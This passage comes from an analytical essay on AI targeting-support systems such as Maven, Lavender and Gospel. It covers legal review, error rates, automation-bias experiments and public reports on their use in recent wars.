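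Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, reaches much the same conclusion by interpreting the word "means". He adopts a common definition of means as equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He therefore counts Lavender and Gospel, Israeli systems that reportedly suggest people and buildings to attack, as means even though people make the final decisions. He excludes software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate. Blanchard and Bruun report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) treats decision support built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and decision support that influences how forces use weapons as a method.

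There are reasonable arguments against treating targeting software as a "means of warfare" that requires legal review. Lawyers long equated "means" with weapons, and a ranked list of targets does not itself injure anyone. A broad definition would also be hard to limit, because radios and spreadsheets affect offensive capability too. A post on the ICRC's blog (2022) describes how reviews have widened to cover cyber tools, but it excludes espionage as merely passive collection of information. Fusion software does not fit neatly into either category, because it turns information that others have collected into a target nomination.

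Klonowska's criteria largely settle where review should stop, because an item has to meet all of them. The argument that a list injures nobody seems weaker. A missile's targeting sensor injures nobody either, yet the Netherlands and Switzerland say that a review of a missile system must consider the sensor if it is a critical component.

Allied governments have promised less than these scholars want. The United States is not a party to the Protocol and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law. It conducts reviews as a matter of policy, and only of "weapons or weapon systems". Denmark's military manual lists weapons, weapon systems and delivery systems for review. Britain conducts its own review even when another state has already reviewed the equipment. Australia plans to extend its reviews of autonomous weapons across their lifecycle. As Buchan cites them, none of these statements expressly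 covers software that only makes recommendations. He also cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than twenty countries are known to conduct legal reviews. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that states and experts have yet to address decision support systematically.

A review could still have helped the people in the warehouse, because reviewers can approve a system with conditions. Buchan imagines an armed vehicle that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed in good weather, but badly otherwise. The reviewer gives commanders a checklist based on those limits. In the warehouse case, one condition could have been a two-year limit on database entries.

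However, reviewers assess normal or expected use, and Assaad and Dorsey think Lavender and Gospel could in principle have passed a formal Article 36 review. They attribute the problems to how staff used the systems, especially the speed and volume. If a headquarters plans from the start to spend two minutes on each building, that is the expected use, and a reviewer ought to ask about it. States usually keep these reviews secret, so outsiders will rarely learn whether a reviewer asked.

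### Precision and recall

Reviewers also depend on test results, so it matters what the tests measure. Engineers test a detection model on images that people have labelled, and they count the objects the model missed and the objects it labelled wrongly.

Recall = correct detections ÷ all the real objects in the images

Precision = correct detections ÷ all the detections the model made

In an invented example, a set of images shows 1,000 trucks, 50 of them military. The model finds 40 of the 50, a recall of 80 percent. It also labels 38 of the 950 civilian trucks as military, so 40 of its 78 detections are correct, a precision of 51 percent.

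Suppose the enemy now hangs nets over its vehicles and the model finds only 20 of the 50. Recall falls to 40 percent. The 38 false alarms remain, so precision also falls, to 20 out of 58, or 34 percent. Mislabeled civilian trucks therefore make up a larger share of what the reviewer sees.

A change of location can have a similar effect without any camouflage. In a town where only 10 of the 1,000 trucks are military, the original model finds 8 of them and mislabels about 40 civilian trucks as military, so precision drops to 17 percent while recall stays at 80 percent. Staff who rely on the precision measured in the first test will trust far too many of the military labels.

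Weather and lighting change the images and can increase both kinds of mistake at once. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026) describes this brittleness as an old problem that convinced many analysts that only people could read complex scenes. The problem has persisted in Ukraine. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven, the algorithms sent there struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged.

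Models give each detection a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which a box appears on the screen. Raising the threshold usually improves precision, so a larger share of the boxes are correct, but it lowers recall, so the system misses more real targets. A commander worried about missing a missile launcher will want a low threshold, while people who live near a warehouse that the model could mistake for a target would want a high one. Someone with authority over targeting should therefore probably choose the threshold.

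Confidence scores can also mislead. If a model is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the labels it scores at 90 percent confidence are right. Major General Daniel Simpson told Defense One, in remarks that Military Times repeats, that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting tool was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. Simpson blamed the training data. A reviewer cannot detect this overconfidence from the score on the screen, so an army can find it only by checking labels against what was actually on the ground.

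### The 60 percent figure for Maven

The best-known accuracy figure for an American targeting system, from a Bloomberg report of late February 2024, is that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, says the figures come from tests and the analysts worked with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. It also says the training data was weighted towards deserts and the success rate dropped elsewhere. Military Times attributes the numbers to Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report, and gives a rate below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility.

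So the figure is more than two years old, and an article that quotes it in 2026 is not reporting a new test. Neither retelling gives the date of the test, the number of images, which objects were in them, or what counts as "correctly identifies". If the 60 percent is recall, Maven missed four in ten objects. If it is precision, four in ten of its labels were wrong, and that kind of mistake can lead to the bombing of a food warehouse.

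Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an older, higher figure. It cites a Defense One report that, a week into the first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video from the Middle East with about 80 percent accuracy. The two figures probably describe different images and tasks, so the difference doesn't show that Maven got worse.

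There is little newer evidence. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, claims "high accuracy" for it in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. CSIS writes that by all accounts the Maven Smart System's performance has improved dramatically since 2024. Both may well be right, but the Pentagon does not seem to have published a comparable figure since, so outsiders cannot tell how out of date the 60 percent figure is.

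### Testing the software together with its users

The comparison is also between software and people, but the army uses people with software. Staff could do worse with a better model if they stop checking its output, while even a mediocre model could be safe if staff have time to check.

Suppose that a target list of 60 buildings includes 15 civilian buildings by mistake, so the list is 75 percent correct. Reviewers who have twenty minutes per building catch 12 of the 15 errors and approve 48 targets, of which 3, or about 6 percent, are wrong. Reviewers who have two minutes per building catch only 3 errors and approve 57 targets, of which 12, or 21 percent, are wrong. (The catch rates are invented, and the example assumes that both groups approve every valid target.) A test of the algorithm alone gives 75 percent in both cases, even though the second group approves four times as many civilian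 buildings.

Tests should therefore cover the system and its ordinary users together, working at a wartime pace. Testers could give a staff two hours to review sixty files and plant errors in some of them without saying which, such as an entry that is six years old or a phone that belongs to a neighbor. They would count how many planted errors the reviewers caught, how many valid targets they rejected, and how long they took. Repeating the exercise at different speeds would show the pace at which reviewers start missing many more errors. Commanders could use that result to set an evidence-based limit on targets per reviewer, which none of the allied policies includes. Repeating the exercise without the software would show whether the software helped.

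In the US Army 18th Airborne Corps' exercises with Maven in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000, according to an assessment by Probasco that CSIS quotes. That is a real achievement in staffing, but it doesn't show whether the 20 people caught the system's wrong labels. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an earlier live-fire exercise, in 2020, in which soldiers confirmed the program's suggestion of a decommissioned tank as a target and the system passed the message to a rocket launcher. Confirming a tank on an army base is little evidence of how well soldiers would judge a harder target, such as a building that has changed hands.

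Assaad and Dorsey argue that no dataset can capture a whole operating environment and that simulations cannot fully reproduce battle. Reviewers who know they are being tested may also check more carefully than they would after days of war, so the catch rate from an exercise is best read as an upper bound. Separate experiments have examined how reviewers behave under such conditions.

### What an update does to an earlier approval

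A test result applies to one version of the software, and fusion software changes constantly. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), uses the word "tinkering" for the continual modifying, retraining and fine-tuning of models. She told the University of Amsterdam (2026) that engineers tinker alongside commanders, that forces usually cannot test the updated systems adequately, and that a small change in code can have big consequences. She still considers the practice necessary, and it is hard to disagree, since soldiers may find that a model fails in rain and need it fixed.

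Lawyers disagree about when a change to a system calls for a new legal review. Buchan would require one only after a "material change", such as turning software that defends a network into software that attacks the intruder's network, but not after a change such as making a drone lighter to save fuel. Britain's stated test is stricter, since any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review. Assaad and Dorsey doubt that one review before deployment is enough for systems that learn, and suggest continuous or repeated review. They also point out that people can change a system's function without editing its code. Maven's move from analysing video to targeting would be a reason for a new review on almost any view.

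Buchan's threshold is sensible for drones, where an engineer can predict the effect of making one a kilogram lighter, but it is harder to apply to a retrained model. Adding images of snow-covered tanks might improve recall in winter but also make the model label more snow-covered tractors as tanks, and nobody will know until they test it. A workable rule would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update, and to return the system for legal review if the results fall below an agreed level or if it gains a new function or area of use.

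Connecting a new data source can invalidate a system's approval even if no model changes. US Central Command's version of the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, and industry sources say the number has since grown. Those 179 sources form 15,931 possible pairs, far more than a test team could examine one by one. In the warehouse case, the detection model could pass all its tests on the day somebody connected the phone data, and the building's score would still jump from 50 to 75 percent.

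Adding a language model changes what needs testing, because precision and recall do not measure the quality of a written summary. CSIS describes language models in the Maven Smart System that answer analysts' questions and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A summary from one of these models could describe the warehouse accurately in every sentence but omit the date of the database entry. A suitable test would use files with known defects and count how often the summaries mention them. The Pentagon would have to repeat the test each time it changed models, because results from one model may not hold for another. It set out to replace Claude after its dispute with Anthropic, and Palantir, which builds the platform, advertises that its software can work with many different models.

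### Who does the testing

Developers and programme offices benefit when a system tests well, so in 1983 Congress set up a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee tests of major systems with typical users in realistic conditions. The office reports to Congress as well as to the defence secretary. It is the closest thing the United States has to an independent judge of whether soldiers can use a system properly.

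In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive). He argued that it duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year. A later budget request sought to reduce its funds by two-thirds. The director is still legally independent, but with half the staff the office will presumably have to rely more on tests that the services run on their own purchases.

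A March 2026 memorandum by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made the Maven Smart System a formal acquisition programme and, as Military Times reports, pushed for its adoption across all the services by September. According to CSIS, the memorandum also moved oversight of the system to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which had published the department's 2024 guidance on testing AI models. The same office is now responsible for spreading the system and for much of the advice on how to evaluate it. Such overlap is common in large bureaucracies, but it makes an outside tester more useful. A small team that did not answer to that office could plant a few outdated entries in the next exercise and count how many the reviewers find.

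## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Researchers also study automation bias by giving people wrong answers and counting how many they catch. They distinguish two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, such as a label that wrongly identifies a warehouse as a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software raised no alert, for example about a clinic next door. Most experiments measure errors of commission, which are easier to stage.

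In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot air defence missiles contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the accidents partly to an organisational habit of defaulting to the automatic settings.

The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting sound advice from a machine, and it can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

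### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn ran the largest of these experiments, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China. Participants saw a picture of an aircraft and decided from the shape of its wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then recommended an answer, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

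Participants switched in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate was 20 percent for people who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding.

Switching measures influence rather than error, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The participants were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct practice rounds out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. A person who can barely tell the aircraft apart has good reason to give weight to a well-tested algorithm's advice.

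In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer from the picture, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and civilians did so 9.0 percent of the time.

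Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the researchers found rates of 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the other group. These rates are more useful for judging reviewers. Even the cadets, with the evidence in front of them, accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve.

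Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 percent of the time, which would make aversion by far the bigger problem, but that figure is probably too high. They write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets did five easier rounds each, and about 44 percent of all rounds came with AI advice, so roughly 519 easier rounds would have included advice. They counted 516, which is nearly all of them. They therefore seem to have counted cadets who were already right and kept their answer when the AI agreed, which isn't aversion.

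Holbrook, Holman and colleagues found much more deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw eight aerial images in succession, each shown for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall the symbol. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They then chose again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them it could be wrong, and the instructions reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

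| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their judgement when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their judgement 67.9 percent of the time when a humanoid robot disagreed with them, and 65.1 percent of the time when a plain machine disagreed through a text box. This matters because targeting software looks much more like a text box than a humanoid. In both experiments, people who changed their minds had initially been less confident.

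The task was a memory test set in a fictional drone scenario, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it did not model military procedure. A real reviewer could enlarge the image, open the file or ask for another drone flight. Participants also never learned whether they had been right, so they could not discover that the robot's advice was random. This lack of feedback is fairly realistic, because a reviewer in a war may not learn what was in a building for months, if ever.

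The experiments differ in too many ways to compare their rates directly, but much of the gap is probably because the cadets could check the AI's answer against the picture, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory. A reviewer who sees a label and three icons for the warehouse is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. Showing the date of the database entry and a recent image would bring the reviewer closer to that of the cadets.

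### Professionals and soldiers

Kahn and colleagues call their study the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but their participants were students with an average age of about 23. Earlier work by Lushenko and Sparrow asked military participants about their attitudes to AI rather than testing whether they caught its mistakes. Few experiments so far have presented serving officers with wrong target identifications, and Kahn and colleagues suggest testing mid-career and senior officers next.

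Evidence from other professions is mixed on whether experience helps. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study of mammograms in which less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow an AI system. It also cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots made more errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested professional radiologists and found that AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but extra information about the case did. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they knew themselves.

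The second mistake could easily happen with the warehouse. The software's 75 percent, or odds of 3 to 1, already includes the old database entry. A conscientious reviewer who opens the file and finds the words "ammunition store" might treat them as new evidence and multiply the odds by three again, raising them to 9 to 1, or 90 percent. Checking the file would then have made the reviewer more confident in the wrong answer. This error in reasoning doesn't depend on the subject, even though radiologists don't face an enemy who hides things from them.

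*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advice on values instead of facts. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in a command-and-control simulation, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. They then faced a hypothetical war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed the civilians, and 30 cadets changed their answer. It then recommended protecting the civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and human advisers had almost the same influence.

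This is closer to weighing proportionality than to identifying a target. The result suggests that an adviser can affect a commander's judgement just by choosing which consideration to raise, without supplying new facts. But the dilemma had no right answer, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answers only because they were asked again. The options also involved between four and six million deaths, which is far removed from a decision about one building.

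The US Air Force has run trials with serving personnel in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third trial of 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with tools from seven development teams. The tools generated courses of action, such as the routes a bomber could take to a target and the refuelling and jamming it would need. DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, a US military account, reports that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were viable. People typically took 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their plans were viable.

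That is a large difference, although the comparison is between the best machine and typical human performance. In another 2025 trial, two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem, according to *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026). If 3 percent were unworkable, that would be about 180 solutions. The systems also ranked the solutions, so a commander in a hurry would probably look at only the first few.

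None of these figures measures how often operators caught a bad plan. A viable plan also need not have a lawful target, since a plan to bomb the food warehouse could get the fuel, timing and route right. The Air Force held a larger trial in May 2026, and its programme director reported faster decisions while the data were still being analysed (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*). At a later trial, researchers collected data on operators' workload. One of them said that a well-designed system can free up an operator's attention (Executive Gov, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*). Commanders decide whether operators use that attention to check targets more carefully or to process more of them.

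### How much can a review team check?

To illustrate error rates like these with invented numbers, suppose a headquarters uses software that recommends 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers who catch half of the wrong ones let 50 through.

Keeping ten reviewers on duty around the clock takes about thirty people in eight-hour shifts and provides 10 × 24 × 60 = 14,400 minutes of review time a day. For 1,000 recommendations a day, that is 14.4 minutes each, or 7.2 minutes per reviewer if each recommendation needs two. Both figures assume that nobody takes a break, waits for an image or spends an hour on one difficult case. If a proper check takes one reviewer twenty minutes, the team can finish 720 recommendations a day, and the other 280 have to wait. Reviewers in some wars may have had far less time, though press accounts from Gaza are disputed.

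Reviewers also reject correct recommendations. If they reject 10 percent of the 900 correct ones, they approve 810. With the 50 errors they also approve, the total is 860 approved targets, of which 5.8 percent are wrong. The table compares this result with other invented cases. In cases with two reviewers, either can reject a target.

| Review | Wrong targets approved | Good targets rejected | Total approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
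|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |
| One reviewer, who catches 50% of errors and rejects 10% of good targets | 50 | 90 | 860 | 5.8% |
| One more sceptical reviewer, who catches 80% and rejects 30% | 20 | 270 | 650 | 3.1% |
| Two independent reviewers, who each catch 50% and reject 10% | 25 | 171 | 754 | 3.3% |
| Two hurried reviewers, who each catch 30% and reject 10% | 49 | 171 | 778 | 6.3% |

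A second reviewer halves the number of errors only if the two work independently and stay as careful with half the time each. If each catches only 30 percent of the errors in 7.2 minutes, two reviewers let through almost as many wrong targets as one and reject far more good ones. Two people who rely on the same label also tend to miss the same errors, so the true result could be worse.

The single reviewer in the second row rejects 140 targets. Of those rejections, 50 prevent attacks on the wrong place and 90 are mistakes. A commander who looks only at the rejections will conclude that reviewers are wrong almost two-thirds of the time, and may tell them to stop rejecting good targets.

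If a reviewer rejects a good target, such as a missile launcher, it may kill people the next day. Reviewers can also send a doubtful building back for a new image, and most of the 90 good targets would then be delayed instead of lost. This works well for a warehouse, but a launcher may move before the new image is taken.

The share of errors that reviewers catch can also change with the software. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. Suppose reviewers catch half of 100 wrong recommendations, so 50 get through. An update then cuts the number of wrong recommendations to 20, and reviewers, who now rarely see an error, catch only 10 percent of them. Eighteen wrong targets get through, which is far fewer than 50 but nearly twice the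 ten that would have got through if reviewers had stayed as alert as before.

### Training, uncertainty and judging first

Kahn and colleagues see their results as a hopeful sign for training, because West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with grave consequences. They acknowledge that they can't prove the training made the difference. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and people who choose a military academy may already differ from other students. Knowledge of AI also did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice in their analysis, which makes it harder to credit lessons about AI in particular. Practice at the task itself, or a habit of sticking to one's own judgement, might matter more.

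Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. This is another reason for caution about short courses, since a one-hour introduction might make wary beginners more trusting. That is only a possibility, because the survey compared different people and did not train anyone. An army could test it cheaply by giving reviewers the same planted errors before and after a course.

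Another remedy is to tell people how far to trust a system. In the aircraft experiments, the researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in training. Cadets switched answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 percent when it was described as in training. Among the comparable civilians, the description made almost no difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is well calibrated. But the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random, so the cadets were responding to a description that had no bearing on whether the advice was right.

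Reviewers benefit from heeding a machine's stated confidence only if that confidence is accurate. The Air Force's experimental targeting tool was overconfident, so it would have misled a reviewer who paid attention to its stated confidence more than one who ignored it.

In *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a paper for a NATO meeting, Chiou and Lee argue that more information alone will not secure control. Too much of it can tire people and lead them to hand over both the work and the feeling of responsibility. They want systems that respond to the user, for example by detecting when a person has missed a relevant signal. In the warehouse case, the software could interrupt a reviewer who was about to approve the target without opening a six-year-old entry. Chiou and Lee are still turning their idea into a measure that others can test, so little evidence supports it yet.

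Explanations have a similar weakness. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the most effective designs prompt users to verify the output independently. Simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. In the warehouse case, an explanation such as "three sources agree" would probably do more harm than good.

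A system's wording may also affect how much people trust it. In the *Teammates Instead of Tools* experiment, a software agent helped people to label targets but never explained its choices. People distrusted it more when it reported what it "thinks" a target is than when it reported that it had "marked" one. The paper suggests that "thinks" may prompt people to ask why, while they accept "marked" without question. If so, a little distrust is useful, and "possible arms depot" is a better label than "arms depot".

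Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only when they ask for it. They cite a study by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a healthy meal-planning task. A military reviewer might watch drone video of a loading bay, write down "trucks, owner unclear", and only then see the machine's label.

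Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's advice is worth trying, but it can't be enough. Participants in Holbrook's experiments and in both aircraft studies did this, and many of them still abandoned their judgement once the advice arrived. These experiments had no comparison group that saw the advice first, so judging first may still have helped somewhat. The procedure after a disagreement probably matters as much. Asking the same person to choose again, with no new evidence, encourages them to give in. A headquarters could instead respond to any disagreement by getting a new image or asking a second analyst who hasn't seen either answer.

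For moral judgements, Tossell and colleagues recommend presenting competing considerations together, because their cadets responded so strongly to whichever came last. A system that proposed a strike on the warehouse could show the military advantage and the residents of the flats on one screen.

All of these measures take time. If judging first adds three minutes to each review, the ten reviewers need fifty more hours in total for their 1,000 recommendations. None of the experiments tested whether a reviewer with fourteen minutes catches more errors than one with seven. The harder aircraft rounds gave people less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the results don't separate the effect of haste from the effect of having less information. Armies therefore have little published evidence for setting a minimum review time.

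### Errors people make without AI

Defenders of these systems reply that people also make mistakes without AI, and the experiments support them. Holbrook's participants misidentified 28 to 35 percent of targets before the robot gave any advice, and more than half of the human plans in the Air Force trial were not viable. Distrusting every recommendation isn't safe either if the reviewer's own judgement is worse than the software's.

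A fair comparison needs the number of errors as well as the rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a staff without AI approves 100 targets a day and 15 are wrong. The staff in the earlier example approves 860 with the software's help, and 50 are wrong. The error rate falls from 15 percent to 5.8 percent, but the number of wrong targets more than triples. A commander can truthfully report that the software made targeting more accurate, even though the army now attacks 35 more wrong targets a day.

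## Reports on systems in use

Outsiders can't compare error rates with and without AI for the systems that armed forces use today, because no military appears to publish how many recommendations its reviewers receive, how long they spend on each or how many they reject. Public information about human review in recent wars comes from four other kinds of source. Officials describe the procedure that staff should follow. Officers who served in targeting units describe what happened around them, usually anonymously. Contractors say how much labour their software saves. Monitoring groups count strikes and deaths, mostly without knowing whether software was used in a given attack.

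### The Maven Smart System in the war with Iran

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. According to Military Times, it also classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans in near real time. Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote a history of Project Maven, called it "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Users see a map with white dots, each with its coordinates, elevation, a description and a label as friend or foe. The US military has more than 25,000 accounts on the system, in every combatant command.

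In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson also said that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven from day to day, wanted to bypass the intelligence organisations and deliver AI directly to the officers who run operations. His frustration is understandable, since the separation between intelligence and operations caused delays and lost information. But NATO's doctrine relies on that separation when it has intelligence staff check what a building is used for before operations staff work on it. If operations officers see the AI's labels first, someone has to deliberately restore that check.

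According to Military Times, Anthropic's Claude ranks targets within the system by strategic importance, partly on its own, and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Neither task involves firing weapons, but the legal drafts could strongly influence a reviewer. A language model could write a well-written and legally correct explanation of why an arms depot is a military objective, and attach it to a food warehouse. A lawyer with little time would then be reading an argument for the strike instead of asking what the building is. It is unclear from the reports whether military lawyers relied on these drafts, rewrote them or ignored them. The Pentagon has since set out to replace Claude, so the arrangement may have changed.

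US Central Command, which ran the campaign, has officially confirmed less than the press coverage suggests. It told Manson that it used a variety of AI tools and that they cut some processes from days or hours to seconds, but it did not name Maven. Manson reports separately that the tools included Maven with Claude. Central Command also did not specify which processes now take seconds, which matters more than which tools it used. Reviewers may have gained time to look at targets if the software replaced the copying of coordinates between systems, but they lost a safeguard if it replaced an analyst's check.

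The United States announced that it had struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, reports that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that period. Since that is fewer than 1,000, some of the targets presumably came from elsewhere, such as plans staff had prepared before the war. Manson likewise cautions that the total isn't necessarily the result of AI. By the 32nd day the administration claimed 11,000 targets, an average of a little over 300 a day after the first day.

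The opinion article *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), citing Reuters, gives a later total of 13,500 American strikes and says that Maven supported almost all of them. This figure is often quoted as proof that AI drove the whole campaign, but "supported" could mean that the software found the target, displayed a target people had found years earlier, or passed the order to a ship. A reviewer's task is quite different in each case.

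These counts don't measure how long anyone spent on a target. Staff can check a fixed naval base months before a strike, so a thousand strikes in a day need not mean a thousand reviews that day. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has come closest to giving a figure for labour. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, he said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq took 50 to 100 people six months. In the Iran war, he said, one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks.

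Sankar's claim implies that the working time per target fell from 52 hours to about five minutes. Fifty people who work 40 hours a week for 26 weeks put in 52,000 hours for 1,000 targets. One person who works twelve hours a day for two weeks puts in 168 hours for 2,000 targets.

This is a sales claim from a company with a $1.3 billion contract for the system, and Sankar did not define "work". He may have meant only matching weapons to targets, with analysts and lawyers doing their part separately. But if the 52 hours included debate about what a building was used for, an army that advertises the saving should be able to show what happened to that work and which checks it kept.

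Statements that people remain in charge are common. A Pentagon official made one to Bloomberg for its report on the revised targeting doctrine. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former director of intelligence at Central Command, told a CSIS panel that a commander "will ultimately be held responsible — not a machine or a software engineer", according to Military Times. Her principle is sound, and states with armies broadly accept it, but it only establishes who is responsible for a strike. A commander can be held responsible without having had the means to make a good decision.

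Central Command may not always be able to say afterwards what the software contributed. Its technology chief publicly credited Maven with helping to find targets for strikes in Iraq in February 2024. Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such American declaration about individual strikes. According to The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026), the command later said it "did not know" about AI's role.

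The system's use will probably keep growing. The Pentagon's memorandum of March 2026 made it a programme of record, and Manson explains that this status brings steady funding from Congress.

### NATO's purchase

NATO has bought its own version of Palantir's Maven Smart System, called Maven Smart System NATO. Its communications agency and Palantir completed the contract in March 2025, about six months after the alliance set out its requirements. Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that plans and runs NATO's military operations, uses it. The system's announced purposes include intelligence fusion, targeting and planning.

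The purchase partly addresses the lack of "target automation tools" that NATO's targeting doctrine noted in 2021. The doctrine has not changed, so its validation board now has a much faster source of candidate targets but the same rules for examining them. NATO has published little about how its staff must check what the system shows, or how many targets one reviewer may handle.

American experience with Maven applies only partly to NATO's version, which has different users and presumably different data sources. Countries withhold sources from each other, so an allied officer may receive a label without the source that an American analyst could trace it to. The officers who hold a national veto would then find it harder to tell how old a database entry is.

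### Gospel and Lavender

The public evidence on Israel includes plenty of testimony about review but hardly any official figures, which is almost the reverse of the American evidence. It began with two investigations by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. He described the Gospel, which suggests buildings to attack, in November 2023 and Lavender, which marks people, in April 2024. Common Dreams reports that six intelligence officers with first-hand involvement spoke to Abraham for the Lavender investigation.

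The officers described the Gospel mainly as a way to produce targets quickly. Longreads (2023) quotes the finding that it generated them almost automatically, far faster than had been possible before. *Everything is intentional*, an account of the investigation by the campaign group BDS Movement, quotes one officer as saying that the emphasis was on quantity rather than quality, though a person would review the targets before each attack.

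The first investigation, +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*, blames wider permission to bomb non-military targets and looser limits on expected civilian deaths, as well as AI. A source in the investigation insisted that the army knew how many civilians were in each home and accepted that strikes would kill them. If that is right, the people in charge of some strikes that killed families had the time and information needed for human control, understood the likely result and went ahead. Better review of the software would not have stopped them, because their decision was about how much harm to accept.

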